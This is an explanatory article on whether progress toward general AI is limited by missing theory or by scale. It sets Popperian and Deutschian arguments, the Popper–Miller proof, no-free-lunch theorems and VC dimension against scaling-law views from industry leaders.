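# Does theory or scale limit progress toward general AI?

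## What the question asks

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI in the literature, is an AI system that can learn and solve problems across the whole range that people can. Researchers disagree about what it would take to get there from present systems. Some think an idea is missing, either about how minds create knowledge or about how a learner grasps cause and effect, and that no amount of data or computing power will make up for it. Others think the main methods already exist and that progress comes mostly from applying them on a larger scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of general AI.

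### How developers build a model

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Most current models use a layout called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism lets the network give more importance to the most relevant parts of the input, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

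Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model contains broad information but isn't specialised for any particular task. Developers then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earns rewards. The rewards may come from people's ratings or from automatic checks on maths answers or code.

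A trained model also uses computing power each time it answers, called inference compute, and the amount can vary greatly. A reasoning model, for example, writes out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra steps answers "sugar cube", while one with them considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering coffee. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it does this, so it keeps nothing it works out in a conversation unless developers train it again.

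Scaling a model means giving it more of these inputs: weights, data, training compute or compute at the time of use (inference compute). Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's error to such quantities. For most of the past decade, the gains came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same report, they have come increasingly from the later training stages and from inference compute. A claim that "scaling has stalled" may therefore be true of some inputs but not others.

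### The two positions, and the ground between them

Progress is theory-limited if a missing idea would keep it slow however much data and compute anyone added. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that progress toward general AI is theory-limited. He builds on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. Part of his case concerns a model's hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it can represent. Engineers fix this space when they choose an architecture, a vocabulary and a maximum input length. Training changes the weights but not the space, and extra inference compute only changes how the model draws answers from it. On his account, the model cannot correct an error that no hypothesis in the space can express until an engineer redesigns the system. Thomas also argues that different causal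 structures can produce identical data, so a learner that only observes cannot in general tell what would happen if someone intervened.

He describes his opponents as believing that the fundamental breakthroughs have already happened. He writes that they might accept that planning or causal reasoning needs a few more ideas, but that they consider those ideas minor compared with the scaling laws.

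In an interview by Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 that clever new techniques matter little compared with a short list of inputs. He names raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He says reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern of returns that pre-training showed earlier. This is the scale-limited thesis, that progress follows mainly from adding data and compute to known methods. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects one or two more years of the same scaling to bring what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His company has bet on the thesis,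 so the measurements deserve more weight than his confidence does.

Patel objects that a system with the real core of human learning would not need billions of dollars and custom-built practice environments to learn a spreadsheet program, so perhaps the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei concedes that it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words, more than any person encounters. He guesses that pre-training supplies some of what evolution gives a brain, as well as some of what a child learns, because a network starts from random numbers and a brain does not. If the comparison is sound, the inefficiency is harmless.

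Sarma and colleagues describe a broad middle camp that accepts deep learning as the foundation but expects scaling alone to fall short. Some of its members want targeted improvements, and others want a far more radical break. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, gives several examples. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has founded a company to build systems that predict abstract states of the world instead of words or pixels. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants machines to learn from their own trial and error instead of imitating human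 data. These alternatives still need scale. Models of the physical world, for example, will need far more data than they have had so far.

### Three things called "theory"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "theory", which covers at least three different things.

One is an explanation that the machine itself must create. Thomas calls knowledge explanatory when, among other things, it accounts for observations by proposing unseen mechanisms and supports reasoning about the effects of a change. A system can perform well without such knowledge. Transformer reports that researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City until the predictions were nearly flawless, then found that the city map implicit in the network was full of nonsensical routes. Other networks form better internal models. One trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello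 developed an internal representation of the board.

A human theory of intelligence is an understanding, held by the people building the machine, of what intelligence is and how it arises. AI researchers in the 1970s thought they had one. They took expertise to consist of explicit rules, asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements. These rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Networks that learn from examples later overtook this approach, though their builders had no comparable theory. This is evidence against that particular theory, but a correct one might still save decades of trial and error. A theory of intelligence cannot be strictly necessary for making something intelligent, however, because natural selection produced human brains without one.

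Progress can also come from engineering ideas, such as a new architecture or training method. The transformer is the standard example. It brought large improvements in translation and then in much else without a theory of intelligence, and researchers still poorly understand how the resulting models work internally. Training models to reason in steps was another such idea, and it gave developers a new way to use compute. The claims that progress depended on new ideas and that nobody needed a theory of intelligence can therefore both be true of the same invention.

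Thomas's thesis combines two of these meanings. He holds that a general AI must create explanations and that people do not yet know how to build a machine that does. The second claim does not follow from the first alone. Evolution produced people who create explanations without anyone understanding how, and large-scale training might produce a machine in the same way. To rule this out, Thomas needs his further argument that training never enlarges a hypothesis space.

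The two theses are also not clean opposites if an engineering idea is missing and a scaled-up version of present AI finds it, because compute would then have supplied the idea. Sarma and colleagues record a strong form of scepticism that denies this possibility, on the grounds that present systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would replace them.

### What it means for an input to be the binding constraint

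Almost everyone agrees that ideas and compute both matter for progress toward general AI. The question is which is the binding constraint, meaning the input that would speed progress most if it were increased while the others stayed fixed.

The question is whether compute or ideas are the binding constraint on progress toward general AI. A hypothetical test would compare two copies of today's AI industry, with the same data, after two years. Researchers in the first would get a hundred times as many chips, and the electricity to run them, but would have to keep to their existing architectures and training methods. Researchers in the second would keep their current stock of chips but get every good idea the field would otherwise have found over the next ten years. The binding constraint would be compute if the first industry were closer to general AI, and ideas if the second were.

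The result depends on how much of each input researchers are given, and there is no obvious way to compare a hundredfold increase in chips with a decade of ideas. One option is to measure an idea by the compute it saves. The constraint can also change over time. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning algorithm of the late 1950s and an ancestor of today's networks, had lost out to hand-written rules by 1971. The perceptron's supporters could have done little with a design for the transformer on the computers of that period. The two inputs are also hard to separate in practice, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

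If progress is theory-limited, a hundred times the chips would hardly bring the industry closer to general AI. This is a stronger claim than saying that ideas are the binding constraint, because the notebook could help more than the chips even if the chips still helped a good deal.

### Which general AI?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there" on general AI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that general AI arrived years ago by some older definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the early large language models, which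 were barely articulate but could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Many definitions of general AI are based on performance. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure across ten domains with adapted psychological tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties and compare systems with people. Under these definitions, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its abilities, so scale might be enough, and measurement can show whether it is.

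Thomas defines general AI as a non-biological system capable of the "unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". He avoids defining it by present-day tasks because prehistoric humans had general intelligence but did none of the work that OpenAI's charter refers to. He also separates competence, the ability to use explanatory knowledge, from intelligence, the efficiency with which a system creates it. He thinks many current systems have a lot of competence but little intelligence. A rising test score is therefore not necessarily progress toward general AI. Thomas accepts that no test could settle the matter, but he thinks a varied set of tests would help.

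This makes Thomas's thesis easier to defend and harder to check. If a general AI must by definition be able to revise its own hypothesis space, and if scaling never gives a system that ability, it follows without any experiment that scaling alone cannot produce general AI. Whether he has described scaling correctly remains open. Thomas presents his definitions as conventions and puts the testable claims elsewhere in the paper.

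Other definitions fall between these. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus return to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They argue that success on familiar tasks is not enough to establish it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes the speed of adaptation to new tasks as the measure. The definition of general AI as a system that can learn and solve problems across the whole human range also belongs in this middle group. Such a system needs more than a large stock of skills it has already learned, but nobody has to prove that its abilities are unlimited.

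### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Whether machines can create explanations can be studied through philosophical argument, theorems about what observation can reveal, and experiments. Researchers can check whether trained models contain correct mechanisms, predict the effects of interventions, or produce theories that nobody gave them. There is less evidence on whether people need a theory of intelligence to build general AI. It consists mostly of philosophical argument, the history of the field and expert judgement, although building a general AI without such a theory would settle the point. The role of engineering ideas is the easiest to study with numbers, because researchers can measure returns to scale and estimate how much past progress came from better methods. Those numbers cannot show whether a model explains anything. A discovery made with AI may be strong evidence that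 a machine can form new explanations, while leaving open how much of that ability came from ideas and how much from compute.

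## The philosophical argument that theory comes first

The argument that theory limits progress toward general AI starts with a problem the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739, about what justifies reasoning from things people have observed to things they have not. Popper answered that nobody reasons that way, because people guess theories first and test them afterwards. Deutsch applied Popper's answer to minds and machines.

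### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to a general law or to an unobserved case. For example, a person who has seen a thousand white swans concludes that all swans are white. The conclusion does not follow logically, since the next swan could be black. Induction's past success cannot justify it, because that would use past success as a guide to future success, which is the step Hume questioned. Any further appeal to experience has the same problem, so the justification never ends. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, accepted this argument as conclusive.

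In *The Problem of Induction*, Popper (1953) argues that science can be rational even though no amount of observation can justify a law. He describes an apparent clash between this limit and two other statements: science uses laws everywhere, and only observation and experiment may decide which laws science accepts. The clash disappears, he argues, once scientists treat every law as provisional. They guess a law instead of deriving it from observations, and then try to show that it is false. Logic supports the second step, because a single black swan, if people accept that it is one, contradicts the law that all swans are white. Popper called this process conjecture and refutation.

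Passing a test strongly supports a theory only if the test is severe. Popper's favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so stars near it in the sky should appear shifted slightly outward. In 1919 an expedition led by Arthur Eddington found this shift by comparing photographs of the stars taken during an eclipse with others taken at night. The test was severe because people who did not know the theory would not have expected the shift, and its absence would have refuted the theory. *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957) contrasts this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his thousandfold experience. His theory could explain any behaviour, so observing the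 child could not have refuted it.

In Popper's view, surviving such tests does not make a theory true or even probable. Newton's mechanics passed more tests than any theory before it, but physicists still replaced it. Survival only gives a reason to prefer a theory to rivals that have failed. This is a problem for anyone who has to act on a theory, such as an engineer who wants a reason to think that a bridge will still stand tomorrow. Popper's advice was to use the best-tested theory, while admitting that there is no good reason to expect the choice to succeed. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, a 2020 article, reports that this answer has satisfied few people and argues that it contradicts Popper's own rejection of induction. If passing tests does give some reason to trust a theory, then observations can support theories as well as refute them. That would damage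 Popper's account of when to rely on theories, but not his account of where they come from, which is the part the argument about AI mostly depends on.

### The bucket and the searchlight

Popper called the common-sense view of learning the bucket theory of the mind. It holds that knowledge enters through the senses and accumulates, and that theories summarize it. He proposed a searchlight theory instead. *Searching for the Searchlight Theory*, which traces the idea to the psychologist Otto Selz, describes three stages: a learner has a problem or expectation, tries out solutions, and discards the false ones. The expectation comes first because it determines where the learner looks. Popper once opened a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and the students asked what he wanted them to observe.

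Popper backs up the lecture trick with a more technical argument against Hume, who thought that people come to expect regularities out of habit, after many repetitions. Popper points out that no two events are exactly alike, so one event repeats another only for a creature that already treats certain features as important. He cites a report of puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and ran away. A few days later they ran away sneezing at the sight of a rolled piece of white paper. After a single bad experience, they treated the paper as similar to the cigarette. Earlier repetitions cannot explain this, because the puppies would have had to see those events as similar too. Popper follows these earlier experiences back to expectations that animals are born with, such as a baby's expectation that someone will feed it, though these expectations can be wrong.

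This is a good argument that every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. It does not show that the bias has to be elaborate, or that data plays a minor part once a learner has one.

Popper also placed very few limits on how a conjecture may arise. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* he allows that observations may suggest a guess, although they never logically imply it. He thought that an amoeba uses trial and error just as Einstein did, except that Einstein deliberately looked for his own mistakes. His theory describes how guesses are kept or rejected, so a machine that produced good conjectures after absorbing a great many observations would not contradict it.

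### The Popper–Miller proof

A popular answer to Hume is that evidence makes theories probable instead of certain. Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence, then revise it by a fixed rule. Evidence E supports hypothesis H if the revised probability, P(H | E), is higher than the original, P(H). Popper and Miller (1983) tried to show in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* that support of this kind is never inductive.

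An example with ten playing cards illustrates the proof. Five cards are red, including two aces, and five are black, including one ace. Someone draws a card at random. H is the hypothesis that it is a red ace, and E is the evidence that it is red. P(E) = 0.5, P(H) = 0.2, and H entails E because a red ace has to be red. If the card is red, it is one of five cards, two of which are aces, so the probability of H rises by 0.2, to 0.4.

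Popper and Miller split H into two statements that together are equivalent to it, (H or E) and (H or not-E). With these cards, (H or E) means that the card is red. (H or not-E) means that the card is either black or a red ace; in other words, if it is red, it is an ace.

| Statement | Probability before | Probability after seeing red | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: the card is a red ace | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
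| (H or E): the card is red | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| (H or not-E): if the card is red, it is an ace | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

At the start, seven of the ten cards satisfy the last statement, five of them only because they are black. Seeing that the card is red rules out those five, and only two of the remaining five satisfy the statement.

The same pattern holds for any H and E with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of two statements both being true equals the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability that at least one is true. At least one of (H or E) and (H or not-E) is always true, so the subtracted term is 1 both before and after the evidence, and it cancels. The gain for H is therefore exactly the sum of the two changes:

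- The change in (H or E) is 1 − P(H or E), which is never negative.
- The change in (H or not-E) is −(1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(H | E)), which is never positive.

Popper and Miller see nothing inductive in the rise in (H or E)'s probability, because (H or E) follows from E by logic alone. They describe (H or not-E) as everything in H that goes beyond E. Since evidence never raises the probability of that piece, they conclude that all positive support is deductive. Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, quotes their verdict that the proof is "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation" of probability.

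Thomas cites this proof as a reason to doubt that observation can support universal theories, but his formula is a different one. He divides H into the cases where E is true and the cases where it is false:

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(H and E) × P(not-E) / P(E) − P(H and not-E)

The equation is correct, but Thomas's label for the second term, countersupport to the content that E does not entail, does not fit the ten-card example. The first term is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the second is zero because no red ace is black, even though redness does not entail being an ace. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman had used this split, the mirror image of Popper and Miller's, to argue against them. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction*, a discussion note that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, replies that the split's terms do not measure support for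 parts of H. In this debate, a part of a hypothesis is something the hypothesis implies, and (H and E) is usually a stronger claim than H. Thomas could repair his remark by returning to Popper and Miller's split, but he would then face the objections to it.

### Replies to the proof

Critics accept the algebra, but most of them reject the description of (H or not-E) as the part of H that goes beyond E. For example, H implies that the card is an ace, which goes beyond the card's being red. That the card is an ace does not follow from (H or E), since a red card might be a seven, or from (H or not-E), since the card might be a black seven. It follows only from the two together, so Popper and Miller's second piece leaves it out. Its probability also rises from 0.3 to 0.4 when the card proves to be red. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* gives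 a similar example from geometry, where Pythagoras' theorem needs both the parallel postulate and Euclid's other axioms. It also notes that philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the disputed description.

Popper and Miller conceded such examples in 1987 but replied that none shows evidence supporting a hypothesis without some deductive link between the two. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* explains why this is a poor standard. Two statements have no deductive link in the required sense only if one must be true whenever the other is false. If a hypothesis is certain to be true when the evidence is false, then learning that the evidence is true can only lower the probability of the hypothesis or leave it unchanged. The standard therefore excludes positive inductive support by definition.

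Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the split for the sake of argument but questions the word "deductive". E either entails a statement or it doesn't, whereas the support that Popper and Miller call deductive comes in degrees. He compares two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In one, the probability of H rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and in the other it falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The change in (H or not-E) is −0.2 both times, but the change in (H or E) is +0.3 in the first case and +0.1 in the second. Since the logical relations are the same in both cases, they cannot explain this difference, so the supposedly purely deductive part must depend on something non-deductive.

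*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the result is less surprising than it looks. If support for a hypothesis is the sum of a deductive part and an inductive part, and the deductive part is larger than the total, then the inductive part must be negative, whatever "support" means.

A learner can also satisfy the theorem while forecasting very well. Suppose a large urn holds red and white balls in unknown proportions, and a learner starts by treating every proportion as equally likely. It gives the next ball a 0.5 chance of being red. After 100 red balls in a row, the same rule of revision gives 101/102, or about 0.99. The Popper–Miller split of this gain is roughly +0.50 for the deductive part and −0.01 for the rest. But the first 100 balls do not entail the colour of the next one, and the learner's forecast has still improved. A follower of Popper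 can correctly answer that the forecast depends on the assumption about proportions, which was not learned from the balls. However, that is the earlier point about inductive bias, and it does not depend on the theorem.

The case for a missing theory can rest on a simpler point than the Popper–Miller proof. Bayesian updating shifts probability among hypotheses someone has already listed, but it does not add new ones. The learner at the urn will never consider that a person behind a curtain is choosing the balls unless that possibility was on its list from the start. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch likewise writes that Bayesian updating can adjust or choose among existing guesses but cannot produce new ones.

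### Deutsch's account of explanation

Popper's main demand on a theory was that a test could refute it. Deutsch thinks this is too weak, because plenty of bad theories are testable. He illustrates this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) with the Greek myth of the seasons. Hades abducts Persephone, who then has to return to the underworld every year. While she is gone, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which a traveller to the southern hemisphere could have refuted. But its tellers could then have decided that Demeter chills only the region around her, or replaced the plot altogether. Deutsch suggests a version that explains the same weather equally well, in which Persephone escapes and comes back each spring for revenge, cooling the underworld and driving its heat up to the surface.

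The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round the Sun. Each hemisphere therefore leans toward the Sun for part of the year, when its days are longer and sunlight strikes it more directly, so the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. If they had winter at the same time, nobody could save the explanation by adjusting a detail, because it needs every detail to explain the seasons. Deutsch calls such an explanation hard to vary and considers this the mark of a good one. His criterion convincingly describes what separates the two accounts of the seasons, but there is no agreed way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, which is a problem when judging whether a machine's explanation is good.

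Deutsch believes that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other. So a human brain can think whatever a general AI can, given enough time and memory, which technology can supply. The part about computation is standard, but the step to understanding needs further argument, because a person can carry out every instruction in a program without grasping what the result means.

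By the same reasoning, Deutsch is optimistic that general AI is possible. If brains compute, a computer with the right program could do what brains do. He also holds, following Popper, that every thinking being has to create explanations in fundamentally the same way. A system therefore either has this ability or lacks it, and making a less general system better at its tasks does not bring it closer to having it. He gives the example of chess engines, writing that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from restricting the program more tightly to lines of play that serve a fixed goal. A general AI should be able to choose a more interesting game over a win, or refuse to play. The example fits chess programs much better than language models, which respond to requests on almost any subject.

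### What Deutsch thinks general AI requires

In *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch argued that general AI requires a breakthrough in philosophy. Programmers normally begin with a specification, which states what output should follow from what input. Nobody can write one for creating new explanations, because that would mean knowing the explanations beforehand. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) describes the breakthrough as working out how people come up with explanations and how they criticise them. Until then, Deutsch expected AI to keep improving at particular tasks without approaching human creativity. He compared hoping to build a general AI without understanding how it works to hoping that a skyscraper will fly if it is tall enough.

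Deutsch wrote that the field had made no progress at all toward general AI in six decades and, in the text that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published, that nobody was any better at programming one than Turing would have been. A reader quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that some neural networks and other probabilistic models were important advances. The two were applying different standards. If general AI requires one particular insight, a useful technique that lacks it is not progress toward general AI.

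In 2019 Deutsch rejected the usual way of training AI for the same reason. Developers choose a testable objective and train a program to meet it, but people revise their objectives, like any other ideas, as they learn. He doubted that any test would help developers build a general AI, although he agreed with Turing that people would recognise one when they saw it.

Deutsch was more specific in September 2025, in a public conversation with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravitation and which physicists have sought for decades. He asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if the model could also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. Deutsch said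 he would, and Altman accepted this as the test.

Deutsch wants the machine's story as well as its equations, as evidence that it had a problem of its own and understood why its solution answered it. A correct theory from an enormous blind search might satisfy a physicist but would not meet this test. The standard is also far higher than the one he applies to people, since he regards them all as universal explainers and hardly any of them could pass. He argues that early humans had the full capacity to create explanations and used it for hundreds of thousands of years mainly to copy one another. By that reasoning, a machine that discovers nothing might still be a general AI, so failing the test would prove little.

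Altman's scenario does not require anyone at OpenAI to have solved the philosophical problem first. If a larger model trained by familiar methods passed the test, Deutsch would have to agree that it was a general AI, and his comparison with the skyscraper would be wrong.

### From a theory of knowledge to a limit on machines

The argument for theory-limited progress runs as follows:

1. Observations never yield an explanation by themselves, so somebody or something has to conjecture it.
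2. Good explanations come from conjecture combined with criticism.
3. A general AI is a system that can create and improve such explanations without limit.
4. Present training methods cannot give a machine that ability, however much data and compute developers add.
5. Nobody will find a method that can until people understand how minds create explanations.
6. Progress toward general AI is therefore theory-limited.

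Hume, Popper and Deutsch support the claims about observation and criticism, and Thomas adopts the account of general AI as a definition. None of this establishes the claim about current training methods, which concerns what certain machines can do. A theory of how knowledge grows doesn't settle that without a further premise about how those machines work.

Velthoven and Marcus argue that theory must come first by likening AI to induction. They write that current systems assign more probability to a statement when an observation agrees with it, which is the procedure Popper rejected, and they conclude that AI does not formulate new scientific explanations. But Popper held that induction does not exist, and that animals and people who seem to learn by it are really using trial and the elimination of error. By the same reasoning, a network that has learned something has not done so by induction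 either, so calling its training inductive cannot show that it will fail.

Popper had no doubt that engineers could build an "induction machine" that found the laws governing, say, a sequence of coloured counters. But he argued that the builders would first have to decide which things count as similar and what kinds of law the machine may look for, and so would be interpreting the machine's world for it. This is true, but evolution did something comparable for the puppies and for newborn babies. Since Popper insists that both machines and people have a built-in starting point, the difference between them would have to be that only people can revise theirs.

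Thomas offers two premises that can be checked against how AI systems work and how developers train them. One is that training never enlarges a hypothesis space. The other is his argument about observation and intervention, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Deutsch's premise is that a program trained to meet a fixed objective will never be free to choose its objectives. Evolution is hard to reconcile with this premise. Natural selection favours whatever gets genes copied, a criterion no organism chose, yet by Deutsch's account it produced people who choose their own problems. He considers repeating the process by evolving ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering and might end in a culture that suppresses new ideas, but he does not argue that it could not work.

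## Whether machine learning escapes the argument

The argument that theory must come first still needs a premise about how learning machines work. Thomas's claim that training never enlarges a hypothesis space would provide that premise. He also claims that when a chatbot seems to create knowledge, a person has supplied the ideas.

### Thomas's claims about language models

Thomas compares a language model to a pocket calculator. A calculator contains knowledge of arithmetic, but using it never teaches it a new operation. A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. For an architecture A, a vocabulary of tokens V and a maximum input length L, he defines its hypothesis space as

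H(A, V, L) = { p_θ : θ is a possible setting of the weights }

where p_θ gives the probability of each possible next token after any permitted text. Training changes θ, which moves the model from one member of the set to another, but it never adds a member.

Thomas calls an error unreachable when its correction lies outside the space. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines will never get a planet's orbit right, however many positions an astronomer records, unless somebody enables it to fit curves. Thomas accepts that the space changes when engineers add a longer input, a new kind of data or an external memory, and he makes an exception for systems that can modify themselves.

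Thomas argues that a chatbot's apparent discoveries depend on the intelligence of the person talking to it, which he calls borrowed intelligence. The person chooses each question using background knowledge, notes and criticism of earlier answers, and this steers the model toward finding and fixing its mistakes. People also tend to keep and publish the conversations that went well. In those conversations the model appears to make discoveries, although its weights never changed. Thomas reports no experiment, but his account could be tested by checking whether the discoveries stop when the person leaves.

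### Every learner starts with a bias

Popper denied that anyone can get a theory from observations alone. His argument would easily apply to machine learning if researchers claimed it could do this, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can succeed everywhere using data alone.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a learner that predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N) on each of three mornings. Each prediction is based only on what the oatmeal was like on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The table compares a rule that predicts each day will be like the last with a rule that predicts a change. On the first morning, the first rule predicts T and the second predicts N.

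| History | Errors when expecting a repeat | Errors when expecting a change |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 |
| TTN | 1 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 0 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Both rules get half of the 24 predictions wrong, as would any of the other 126 rules. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general formula. With k possible labels, every learner's average error on unseen cases is (k − 1)/k, the same as random guessing.

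These averages give every history equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumes past mornings carry no information about future ones, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. They defend the weaker conclusion that for any rule that predicts from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, whether or not its designers chose one.

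This agrees with Popper, who thought that an animal needs expectations before it can learn anything. It also means that machine learning is not the bare induction he attacked. Someone who shares Thomas's view could reply that engineers choose the bias, so the learner's success comes mainly from human insight. That would be a serious objection if each new subject needed a specially designed learner.

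*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that the argument does not apply to machine learning on real data. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data rarely has a short program. Among all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data is usually far more compressible, and neural networks seem to favour simple patterns. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and GPT models with random, untrained weights also gave simple sequences higher probability. The researchers also turned tables about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and fed them to networks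 designed for photographs, which still favoured the correct labels over random ones.

A learner with one broad preference for simplicity can therefore work across many subjects without a person redesigning it each time. But these tests measured prediction, and a simple pattern can predict well without explaining anything.

### Falsifiability in learning theory

Popper valued theories that rule out a great deal, because they are easier to refute. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learners generalise, has a similar idea called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compare the two in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*. The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of points for which every possible labelling of the points as + or − is given by at least one hypothesis in the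 class.

Consider a set of hypotheses that each divide a sheet of paper with a straight line, with + on one side and − on the other. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled in eight ways. In two of these the labels all agree, and a line can leave all three points on one side. In the other six, a line can separate the odd point from the other two. These three points can therefore never refute the claim that some line separates the + points from the − points.

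For any four points in a plane, some labelling would refute the claim that a line can separate the + points from the − points. If the points are the corners of a square, this happens when one diagonal pair is labelled + and the other −. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, it happens when that point is labelled − and the rest +. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3.

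Popper's own measure is the largest number of observations that can never refute a theory, however they are arranged. For a dividing line it is 2, because no line can separate the pluses from the minus when three points in a row are labelled +, −, +. Corfield and colleagues say Popper may have made a mistake, since he gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, although three positions in a straight line would refute it. More charitably, they suggest that he was interested in a different kind of learning.

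VC theory usually deals with passive learning. Someone draws a random sample, finds a rule that fits it, and asks how accurate the rule will be on further cases from the same source. The theory gives a probable answer that depends on the rule's errors so far, the sample size and the VC dimension. Popper's scientist, by contrast, looks for the case most likely to break the rule. Suppose the rule is that a flat surface can separate women from men by weight, height and waist size. The scientist already has a woman at 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, and a man at 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. A woman at 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm would refute the rule, because the man's measurements would lie on a straight line between the two women's, and no flat surface could separate him from both.

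A machine can also choose its tests instead of learning from whatever data arrives. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension*, a later comparison, finds ideas closer to Popper's in learning by query, where the learner picks which examples to have labelled. These ideas still differ noticeably from his.

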